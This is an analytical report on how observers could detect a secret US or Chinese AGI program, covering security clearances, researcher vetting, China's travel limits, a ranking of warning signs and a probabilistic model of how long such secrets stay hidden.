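Chinese AI labs have often been more open than American ones. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and described the training method in *Nature* that September, so a halt in publication by a Chinese lab would be stronger evidence of mobilization than one by OpenAI. A lab might still close its models to earn more from them, as American companies have. Government intervention would be a more likely explanation if several competing Chinese labs stopped releasing both weights and technical reports within a few weeks of each other, because each would normally gain customers by staying open when the others closed.

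## Clearances, vetting and travel limits for researchers

A researcher who applies for a security clearance expects to see government secrets, so applications are a more specific sign of secret work than a halt in publishing, which can have many causes. In the United States, the government has to clear both the researcher and the employer before either can handle classified information. This takes many months and requires specialist staff, so a lab joining a secret AGI program would usually have to start preparing well before the work began. However, a lab that only wanted to sell chatbots to intelligence agencies would make many of the same preparations.

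### How a company gets cleared

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it, and the government must have a legitimate need for the company to see secrets. The process has five main steps:

1. The sponsor explains why the company needs access. It can do this before there is a contract, if the company has to see secrets in order to bid.
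2. The company reports who owns and controls it. The government can refuse a clearance if foreigners have too much influence.
3. A senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats obtain personal clearances.
4. The government decides whether the company is eligible. For most companies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this.
5. A company that will store secrets on its own premises gets a separate approval for that.

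DCSA publishes no average time for granting a facility clearance, according to Jones's guide for contractors, *Getting a Facility Clearance*. It handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages of documents a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. It issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025, so one more technology company obtaining one is weak evidence of mobilization for AGI. A chief executive's clearance is equally weak evidence, because even a small classified contract normally requires a cleared senior manager.

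A joint venture can get a clearance only if it is a separate legal entity, such as a company or partnership, and has a sponsor or a classified contract. The AGI joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government that Aschenbrenner imagined might therefore appear in a company register, though probably under a nondescript name. The government can also grant a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract. It confirms such a clearance only to the agency that requested it, so a lab's other customers might never learn of it.

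### How a person gets cleared

Individuals need a sponsor too, normally their employer. The applicant fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant, and other officials then decide. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported DCSA's latest average waiting times for contractors' staff:

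| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance grew from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that Top Secret investigations fell from 157 days to 60, but that figure counts only the fastest 90% of cases and excludes the time taken to decide whether to grant the clearance.

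A Top Secret clearance does not give access to everything at that level. Agencies divide much of their intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), into compartments and approve people for each one separately. Special access programs have their own lists of approved people and security rules. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

People with this access must work in government-accredited rooms. Industry representatives complained in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that discusses industrial security.

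Suppose that in January a lab applied for Top Secret clearances for 300 researchers, about the size of the core team that Aschenbrenner describes, and started building secure rooms. By these figures, the average researcher would have a clearance by the end of August, but the rooms would take until at least the following January, and perhaps until July. Few applicants would fail, since officials decide in the applicant's favor in 98% of cases.

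A government in a hurry could clear researchers faster and avoid waiting for new secure buildings. One Air Force trial cut the processing time for SCI access by 60% to 80%, according to the NISPPAC minutes, and the government could also process the lab's applications first. Congress has approved a trial of shared classified facilities, so that small contractors and universities don't have to build their own. The lab's researchers could also work at a national laboratory that already has secure rooms. The lack of a new secure building at a lab is therefore weak evidence that its researchers are not doing secret work.

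### Which steps outsiders can see

Official clearance statistics are too coarse to reveal a program of 300 researchers. DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 that spring, and 300 people would be only 0.2% of that total. The Performance Accountability Council attributes the rise to alerts from automated monitoring of clearance holders and a surge of requests from the military and other agencies. Without that explanation, an analyst might have mistaken the rise for a sign of mobilization.

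Clearance investigations are hard to hide from people who know the applicant, because investigators interview former colleagues. Those colleagues learn that the applicant is seeking a clearance, but not what it is for. If investigators asked one university department about a dozen former students working at the same lab within a month, the professors would probably tell each other about the interviews.

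Job advertisements are the best source for everyone else. Federal rules forbid a company from using its facility clearance for promotion but allow it to advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. A company that needs cleared specialists quickly has to state that requirement in its advertisements, because someone who already has a clearance can start months earlier than someone who doesn't.

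### OpenAI's security postings

OpenAI has advertised several jobs for people to build and run its classified work. The *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* would oversee security for SCI and special access programs, including opening and inspecting secure rooms. Applicants for that job must already have Top Secret eligibility, SCI access and a current polygraph. The *Personnel Security Specialist* would process colleagues' clearances and manage a "high-volume" queue of cases. The *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* would build and manage secure facilities in several places, including San Francisco and Washington.

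An observer can conclude from these postings that OpenAI expects many employees to need clearances and that some will work on programs more secret than an ordinary Secret contract. The special programs manager would also interpret the contract specifications that could show whether a training method was secret, but outsiders are unlikely to see those specifications.

Ordinary sales could explain nearly all of this. OpenAI is one of eight companies the Pentagon chose in May to deploy AI on its classified networks. A supplier to those networks needs people who can enter secure buildings to install and fix software, and security staff to manage their paperwork.

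OpenAI lists "sensitive R&D initiatives" alongside its public-sector projects as work that the security program should support, which fits this explanation less well. The phrase could refer to secret research in the city where the company has its headquarters, or to adapting a finished model to a network with no internet connection. A recruiter may also have used it to make the job sound interesting. None of these three jobs is for a researcher, so the phrase would matter more if OpenAI began to advertise research jobs with the same clearance requirements.

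### Support staff and core researchers

Clearances for the people who design and carry out a lab's main training runs would be the telling sign. A support engineer needs a clearance to see an agency's secret files, but a researcher who trains a general-purpose model on the company's own data doesn't need to see any government secrets. A clearance for that researcher would therefore suggest that the government has made part of the training secret or is contributing something secret to it.

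| Who gets cleared | Ordinary reason | Value as a sign of mobilization |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers and security officers | The rules require it | Almost none |
| Sales and support engineers | Agencies use the lab's finished models | Almost none |
| People who test models for dangerous abilities | The government's tests are secret | Weak; suggests supervision |
| A few researchers in one field, such as cryptography | Their results could damage national security | Weak to moderate, depending on what they do next |
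| Most of the team that trains the lab's main models | Hard to find one | Strong |

Observers may soon be able to test for mobilization by watching whether the proposed clearance requirement for sensitive cryptography work spreads to researchers who work on general training methods.

Both the number of cleared researchers and their jobs matter. A lab might clear a handful of senior researchers just so that intelligence officers can warn them about foreign spies, but it would have little reason to clear 200 people for that.

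Citizenship requirements in job advertisements can also be a sign of mobilization. US law generally forbids employers to hire only citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. If a lab advertised citizen-only engineering jobs on its largest training runs, a secret contract would be a likely explanation. Some employers break this law by mistake, often because they misunderstand export controls, so several such advertisements would be better evidence than one.

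A lab could clear researchers it already employs instead of advertising jobs that require a clearance, so a lack of advertisements is weak evidence against mobilization. In that case, an observer might notice that a team had split. Some members would move to another building, leave their phones outside and stop discussing their work with former teammates.

### Counterintelligence hiring

AI companies are also hiring people to catch spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs:

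| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The companies have also recruited well-known former officials as directors and advisers. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic appointed a former deputy director of the CIA and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA to an advisory council in 2025.

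Some of the new investigators need clearances themselves. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese report on this hiring, describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator with at least eight years of experience and a US security clearance. In early 2024 the company sought an insider-risk investigator with only three years of experience.

AI companies have strong reasons of their own to hire from US intelligence, even though the growth in this hiring looks like preparation for a secret program. In the month before the Nvidia spying allegations became public, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of Strider, an intelligence company, believes foreign states now target big technology firms "in the same way"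 as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in that view, but a lab with secrets worth billions of dollars would want protection even if the government ignored it.

Anthropic's numbers are also evidence against a government program as the cause. Its counterintelligence hiring more than doubled in the year of its dispute with the Pentagon, and it hired more such people than OpenAI did. If the hiring reflected the labs' role in a state project, Anthropic should have hired fewer than OpenAI because of the dispute.

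The government protects the labs unevenly. Military investigators told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, that they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives described this help as often one-sided. The administration has also disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce departments set up to fight technology theft, according to a New York Times report summarized in Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The closure is a counter-indicator because espionage against AI companies is increasing, and a government staking its security on the labs' work would be expected to guard that work more closely. It is only a modest one, since other agencies also investigate spies.

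### Foreign researchers

Many of the people who would be most useful to an American AGI program are not citizens, and non-citizens cannot get a clearance, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. They can receive a limited authorization, but it goes no higher than Secret, covers only one program or project and ends when that work does. The employer also needs an export license or an official decision that the person may see the information.

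Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who cannot get a clearance must be smaller. The labs do not publish their own numbers, but if 40% of a core team of 300 were foreign citizens, a Top Secret program would have to do without 120 people.

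Administration officials have considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, even when no secrets were involved. According to Just Security, The Information reported that industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order. Ten days after that order, the export-control letter to Anthropic had much the same effect as a ban on the company's foreign staff until the government lifted the controls.

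Supporters of a ban on foreign researchers can point out that foreign governments may pressure their citizens abroad, especially those with family at home. Opponents can argue that many of the best researchers would leave for competitors, including Chinese ones. A ban also wouldn't stop a country's own citizens from selling secrets.

Just Security proposes vetting people according to the damage they could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether the models can help with biological weapons or hacking, would have to answer questions about regular travel to certain countries and business ties there. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face continuous checks similar to those for people with access to government secrets.

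California law makes such vetting difficult. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a job candidate must disclose what the investigation covers and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A company would not want to show a suspected spy what it had found. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security AI, already offers willing companies help with vetting.

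A government needs trustworthy people in AI labs whether it wants to race or to supervise, so stricter vetting does not show which it intends. Exceptions for foreigners would be more revealing. A government that suddenly let foreign AI researchers into its most secret programs, or offered them citizenship within weeks, would be accepting a security risk to get the work done sooner. Enrico Fermi, for example, was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. The current rule that generally limits US clearances to citizens rests on a 1995 executive order, so a president could change it without Congress.

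### China's travel limits

China has restricted foreign travel by people in sensitive jobs for years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* lists senior researchers at public institutions, nuclear scientists and top executives of state companies among them. In some cases the limits also affected their families, according to the Taiwanese report *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). Since 2025 the government has extended these limits in several stages to private AI companies.

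China's limits on travel by AI researchers began as advice. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets or that the American government might detain them as a bargaining chip. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

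By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that companies were asking top researchers to surrender their passports. It dated the first controls at DeepSeek to early 2026, a year later than The Information's report, so it is unclear when the controls became strict.

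China's new national rules on leaving and entering the country, which the government published in July, took effect on September 15, 2026. Citizens who break the rules on technology imports and exports may be barred from leaving, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) adds the condition that the violation could endanger China's industrial or technological security. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that officials could define such dangers vaguely, and that outsiders would learn how officials used the power only from actual cases.

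On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the limits now covered the families of some AI and chip executives. Their spouses and children needed permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. Officials planned to add more people to the list over time. The measure was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

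News sites in several languages covered the family rule, including a Korean one in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), but all of these accounts repeat Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Grabo warned about this kind of false confirmation. The rules of September 15 are firmer evidence because the government published them.

### A state effort or a guard against departures

China's travel limits could be part of an effort to assemble researchers for a state AGI program. They could also be meant to prevent the loss of people and technology to foreign companies. The main evidence for this defensive motive is the case of Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for about $2 billion. According to InternetUA's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the purchase increased officials' fears of losing key technology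 and talent, and Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the deal.

Meta's purchase of Manus helps explain the restrictions of 2026, but not the advice against trips to America, which came at least nine months before the purchase. In 2026 the government restricted startup founders and company heads as well as researchers. Even a founder who no longer writes code can move a company abroad or sell it. Limits on spouses and children also make more sense as a way to prevent emigration than to prevent leaks, since a researcher whose family has to stay in China is more likely to come back.

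The authorities also appear to worry about other kinds of leaks at the labs. InternetUA cites a Gizmodo report from September that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, another AI company, had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. The government would be less likely to need an investigation if it were already directing these labs.

There is also evidence that the travel limits serve a larger purpose. Bloomberg says Beijing now regards private AI engineers as strategic assets, a status it once reserved mostly for people in state institutions. The limits also risk driving away ambitious young researchers, who may emigrate before they become important enough to be stopped at the border. A government that accepts this risk must value the technology highly. But it could value AI for its economic benefits or ordinary military uses without having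 a program to build AGI.

Suppose a Chinese government with an AGI program would be 95% likely to impose such travel limits, while one without a program might be 65% likely to, given China's past practice and the Manus affair. These guesses give a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so the limits should only slightly raise an observer's estimate that China has an AGI program.

Moving researchers into a joint program would be much better evidence of mobilization than restricting their travel, which a government might do only because it worries they will leave. That worry would not explain why leading engineers from Alibaba and DeepSeek were working at the same state institute, for example, if their companies still competed for customers. None of the reports on the travel limits describes such transfers.

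China's recruitment of foreign researchers also fits poorly with a single closed program. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants for foreigners. Employing many foreign researchers would make secrets harder to keep, though the government could place them at open universities and run a secret program elsewhere.

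### What American travel limits would look like

The direct American equivalent would be a rule that AI researchers without clearances need the government's permission to go abroad. No such rule was publicly known in early December 2026. The closest existing rule, in the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), requires contractors' staff who have clearances to report foreign travel and contacts with foreigners. Agencies can impose stricter conditions on people in their most secret programs.

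If the government gave a lab's core researchers security clearances, these reporting duties would follow automatically, so the clearances and the trip reports together would count as one piece of evidence.

The United States has stopped scientists from leaving before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. When he tried to go home, the authorities kept him in the country for five years. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile program. The American government had been trying to keep his knowledge from China and was not using him in a program of its own.

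Travel limits on American citizens would be harder to impose. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the State Department could not refuse people passports because of their political beliefs. In 1981 it allowed the department to revoke the passport of a former CIA officer whose activities abroad were damaging national security. A general travel ban on AI researchers would go well beyond that case. Somebody would almost certainly challenge it in court, and the lawsuit would make the ban public.

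The government could limit travel more quietly by having the labs impose the rules. It could make travel approval a condition of a contract, and the lab could add that condition to its rules for employees with access to model weights. Outsiders might then notice researchers from several rival labs withdrawing from conferences abroad in the same few months. They would have to rule out visa problems first, because a foreign researcher who leaves the United States may have trouble getting back in.

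## Which signs come early and which can be hidden

China's travel limits on AI researchers became public quickly, but they are weak evidence of an AGI program. Transferring the same researchers to a secret institute would be much stronger evidence but might stay hidden for years. Most signs of mobilization involve a similar trade-off. An ideal sign would appear long before the program was running at scale, be hard to conceal and rarely have another cause, but no known sign meets all three conditions.

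### Ranking the signs

The table below rates each kind of sign on three scales:

- **Timing.** An early sign can appear a year or more before the program is running at scale, a middle one three to twelve months before, and a late one after that.
- **Hiding it.** "Easy" means that a government could keep the sign from nearly all outsiders for as long as it liked. "Partial" means that it could delay discovery or disguise the purpose. "Hard" means that it would probably fail within months.
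- **Strength.** A weak sign has a likelihood ratio below 2, a moderate one between 2 and 10, and a strong one above 10.

The ratings are judgments, because there is no completed AGI program to check them against.

| Sign | Timing | Hiding it | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, slogans and new names | Early | Easy | Weak | They commit nobody to anything |
| Task force or AI office | Early | Easy | Weak | Governments also create these to supervise AI |
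| Security hiring at labs | Early | Partial | Weak | Labs advertise the jobs, but need protection from spies anyway |
| Clearances for managers and support staff | Early | Partial | Weak | Ordinary sales to secret agencies require them |
| Construction of a very large data center | Early | Hard | Weak | Satellites show the building, but companies build them too |
| AGI program named in a budget law | Early | Partial | Strong | It takes money from other uses; a small program could use secret funds |
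| Travel limits on researchers | Middle | Partial | Weak | A government may only fear losing people |
| DX rating for training chips | Middle | Partial | Strong | Suppliers see the rating but not the purpose |
| Secret contract covering training methods | Middle | Easy | Strong | Few people see the terms; ordinary purchases don't need them |
| Clearances for the main training team | Middle | Partial | Strong | Investigators question former colleagues; sales don't explain it |
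| Many research groups stop publishing together | Late | Partial | Moderate | Old papers keep appearing for months; one employer may have hired them all |
| Labs hold back their best models for months | Late | Partial | Moderate | Customers notice, but safety problems have the same effect |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | Late | Partial | Strong | Colleagues miss them, but only once the work is starting |
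| State cluster trains models and has no outside users | Late | Partial | Strong | Outsiders can see the site more easily than its use |
| One project receives rival labs' chips | Late | Hard | Strong | The losing labs and their customers have reason to complain |
| An insider reveals the program | Usually late | Hard | Strong | No government can rule it out, but it may take years |

Security clearances for the main training team are probably the best compromise between a sign that comes early and one that is hard to hide. Officials take about four months after the interviews to decide an average Top Secret case, so former colleagues who were interviewed could know about a wave of applications at least that long before most of the team could begin secret work. A budget law would give more notice, but a government that is in a hurry or wants secrecy would avoid asking for one.

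### Why early signs are weak

A government's first steps toward an AGI program take little effort and are easy to reverse, so governments that aren't planning one take them too. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric. By December 2026, nearly two years after Wright's remark, there was still no sign of such a program.

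The Super Intelligence Force also looked more significant at first than it did later. President Trump announced it the week after he met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). This looked like the start of a partnership, but the Force spent its first weeks on incident reports and audits.

Early signs will probably become more common whether or not governments mobilize. Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness that officials would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. They would hold the same meetings and commission the same studies even if they decided against one.

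Later steps are more disruptive, so they have fewer innocent explanations. Moving a lab's best researchers to a guarded site disrupts the lab's business and probably upsets its staff, and few governments would do that just to keep their options open. By then, though, the program may be only weeks from running at scale. Early signs are therefore most useful for deciding where to look. A new task force, for example, is a good reason to start checking who at the labs is applying for clearances.

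### What hiding costs

Secrecy limits whom a program can hire. By one count cited in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and a US program might not be able to complete background checks on many of them. Isolation would put off others. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, thinks that only small groups working directly with the weights would need the strictest conditions. If Nevo is right, secrecy would put off fewer researchers than Ball suggests, and outsiders would have fewer disappearances to notice.

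Early research is easy to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a program eventually has to test them on far more hardware, which is much harder to hide.

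Hiding a large data center brings more people into the secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a state building a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have done such work. An underground or disguised site would probably also cost more and involve more accomplices than an ordinary one. Any site needs cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as researchers, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

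A state could hide the power supply of a medium-sized site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the consumption of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. But the national project that Berg and Ho describe would use the equivalent of 27 million H100s, 270 times as many.

A secret program also gives up public support. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend an open program modeled on Apollo, partly because they expect a secret military one to make the public distrust AI. They also think that trying to restrict knowledge about AGI would probably fail and would slow American progress. A government that followed their advice would announce its program, ask Congress for money and recruit openly, so strong evidence of mobilization would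 appear early. The main argument against openness is how other countries might react. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a US national project would probably alarm other countries, which might then speed up their own work or try to stop the project.

### The chance that a secret gets out

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. Each person who knows it has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know the secret for t years, then:

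P(exposed) = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people exposes the secret in a given year. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as satellite analysts.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: PRISM, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, then worked backward to p. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year (4.09 × 10^−6). The FBI case gave the highest, 2.45 × 10^−4, about 60 times as large.

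Suppose that 10,000 people know about a secret AGI program for three years. With the lowest value of p, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The chance that all 10,000 keep the secret for a year is (1 − 0.00000409)^10,000, or about 96%.
2. The chance that somebody exposes it in that year is therefore about 4%.
3. Over three years, the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−3 × 0.04), or about 11%, roughly one in nine.

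| People who know | Exposed within three years, lowest p | Exposed within three years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 95% |

Programs usually grow, so exposure is likely to come late. If 2,000 people knew the secret in the first year, 8,000 in the second and 20,000 in the third, the total chance of exposure would still be about 11% with the lowest p. But the chance in the first year would be less than 1%, and about two thirds of the risk would fall in the third year, when the program might already be running at scale.

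### Criticisms of the model

The original paper's formula worked only if the number of people stayed constant. For a shrinking group, it allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. A reader pointed out the error three days after publication in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected version again. The error doesn't affect the calculation for a constant 10,000 people, and the one for a growing program uses the corrected formula.

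The corrected formula still treats a yearly probability as if it were a rate, so the rate can never exceed one exposure a year. The highest figures in the table therefore level off at 95% instead of approaching 100%. The effect is small when the yearly chance is only a few percent.

The value of p is a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes used only three cases, all from the United States, and guessed how many people knew each secret. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, though perhaps only hundreds knew. If the true number was 300, p would be 100 times higher, and a program known to 10,000 people would have about a 95% chance of exposure within three years.

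Robbins also objects that the sample contains only exposed secrets, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction by making exposure look too likely. Grimes acknowledges this bias but thinks the inflated headcounts more than offset it. Nobody has the data to settle the matter, so the plausible range around "one in nine" is very wide.

The number of people who know is easier to estimate, at least for the research itself. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for GPT-4 (287), Meta's Llama 3 (529) and Google's Gemini (1,254). These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers. With the lowest p, a secret shared by 1,254 people would have a 1.5% chance of coming out within three years.

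AI could further reduce the number of people who have to know. According to the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AGI would let research go ahead with fewer people than Google needed for Dragonfly or Maven. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven was Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Google's staff learned of both in 2018 and protested. A lab whose AI systems did most of the research would have fewer employees who could object. Some people would still have to know, including the leaders and whoever oversaw the AI systems.

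Vetting may not remove the people most likely to talk. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) describes the typical whistleblower in its sample as middle-aged, well educated and doing well in a large organization. Such a person would probably get a clearance easily. But the cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample leaves out people who complained quietly or went unheard.

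### Why small leaks are more common

Grimes's estimate of how often people leak, p, covers only leaks serious enough to expose the whole secret. Minor leaks happen far more often because they take only a careless remark, so p can be low even though, as Robbins points out, gossip is common.

A leak exposes a program only if the leaker knows what the program is for, has some evidence, and reaches an audience that believes it. If each condition held independently for one leak in ten, one leak in 1,000 would expose the program. The ratio for the Manhattan Project was about that size. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. Even if all of them had known its purpose, Grimes's lowest p would predict fewer than one full exposure in the last two years of the war, compared with the more than 1,500 smaller leaks that security staff investigated.

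Someone watching for an AGI program should therefore expect fragments of evidence, such as a researcher's sudden silence about a project or a supplier's mention of a strange order. A full account from an insider may never come, or only after the program has succeeded. The fragments are useful if they come from people who don't know each other and fit together better than they would by chance.

### Open and closed states

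| Sign | United States | China | Where it is more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and offices | The government publishes most of them, and gaps in the numbering reveal secret memoranda | Leaders can decide in private, and public AI plans are common | United States |
| Budgets | Congress passes funding laws, and the government publishes total intelligence spending | Money moves through funds, banks and state companies | United States |
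| Priority for chips | Ratings pass down the supply chain, and investors may hear of large orders | Officials can instruct state companies directly | United States |
| Large data centers | Permits and utility filings may reveal who will use them | Satellites show them, but state-backed centers are common | United States |
| Clearances | Job advertisements and interviews with colleagues reveal some | Foreigners can see little of the vetting | United States |
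| Missing papers and models | The leading labs already keep their methods secret | Several leading labs publish their weights and methods | China |
| Travel limits | New limits would be unusual and would probably end up in court | Limits are already routine in sensitive jobs | United States |
| Insiders | Journalists, courts and legislators can follow up a leak | Censorship and heavy penalties deter leaks, so foreign spies and emigrants matter more | United States |

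The biggest difference between the two countries is that a year without signs is weaker evidence against a program in China than in the United States. Suppose that a US program would leave a convincing public trace within a year 80% of the time and a Chinese one 30% of the time, and that an observer would see a misleading trace in 10% of years without a program. The likelihood ratio of seeing nothing for a year, with a program versus without one, would then be about 0.2 for the United States (20% ÷ 90%) and about 0.8 for China (70% ÷ 90%). These percentages are guesses, but the evidence should still be much weaker for China.

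Analysts can also go wrong by treating China's secrecy as evidence of an AGI program. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a speculative essay, suggests that a military complex southwest of the capital could conceal an AGI data center. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. It could conceal a data center, but a wartime command center would also have guards and tunnels, so these signs have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

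Electricity is a poor sign in China for a similar reason. Chessen and Martell write that China is adding power generation five times as fast as the United States and planned to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. A few extra gigawatts would be hard to pick out from that growth.

### The objection that 1942 is the wrong model

Many of the strong signs in the ranking come from the Manhattan Project, and critics can reasonably argue that a modern program would look nothing like it. In 1942 the US government had to gather the scientists and pay for the factories, but AI labs already have the researchers, the chips and the money. *Soft nationalization* argues that the government can achieve its main goals through policy levers without owning the labs, so it could just tell them what it wanted.

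Most of the history of military technology supports the critics. Electricity, steel and jet engines were essential to modern armed forces, yet the US government mostly bought them from private companies and kept secret only the last steps that turned them into weapons. Nuclear weapons were an exception because the government controlled almost the whole supply chain. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, which would make it more like electricity than nuclear weapons. *Will the US government control the first AGI?* raises the question of whether government control over major innovations has declined since the 1940s.

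Politics may also rule out a new Manhattan Project. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, reports that a forecasting exercise found such a project infeasible under the current administration, given its view of the government's role in the economy.

In 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models and got labs to pause their encryption research without needing a new site, budget or supercomputer. This further strengthens the critics' case, because a government that can stop research this way may also be able to direct it.

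The objection should change how observers interpret missing signs. If only 40% of US programs would use a separate state cluster, and such clusters almost never appear otherwise, then the absence of one is only weak evidence against a program, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. But a program inside the labs wouldn't necessarily be invisible. Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, relied on existing companies that stayed in private hands, and it still left plenty of traces, including public contracts worth billions of dollars.

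How much a program inside the labs would reveal depends largely on how much the government fears theft. A government that accepted the claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese spies are already inside the labs would want to vet the labs' staff, divide up their teams and probably move the most sensitive work into secure buildings, which would bring back many of the older signs. A government that cared more about speed might accept the risk of theft and leave fewer traces.

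Even in that case, some signs would probably remain. The government would need contracts, because a lab's managers and investors would want payment and legal protection before they gave up control of its research. Publicly traded companies also have to disclose deals large enough to matter to investors. The terms to look for are payments for reaching research milestones, a reserved share of the lab's chips, or a government say in what the lab trains next.

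New directors and security chiefs could give the government a permanent presence inside a lab. Former officials already join AI companies regularly, so their arrival is weak evidence. A government-chosen director or a government veto over company decisions would be stronger evidence. But the United States obtained such a veto over U.S. Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought it, so even a veto can have reasons unrelated to AGI.

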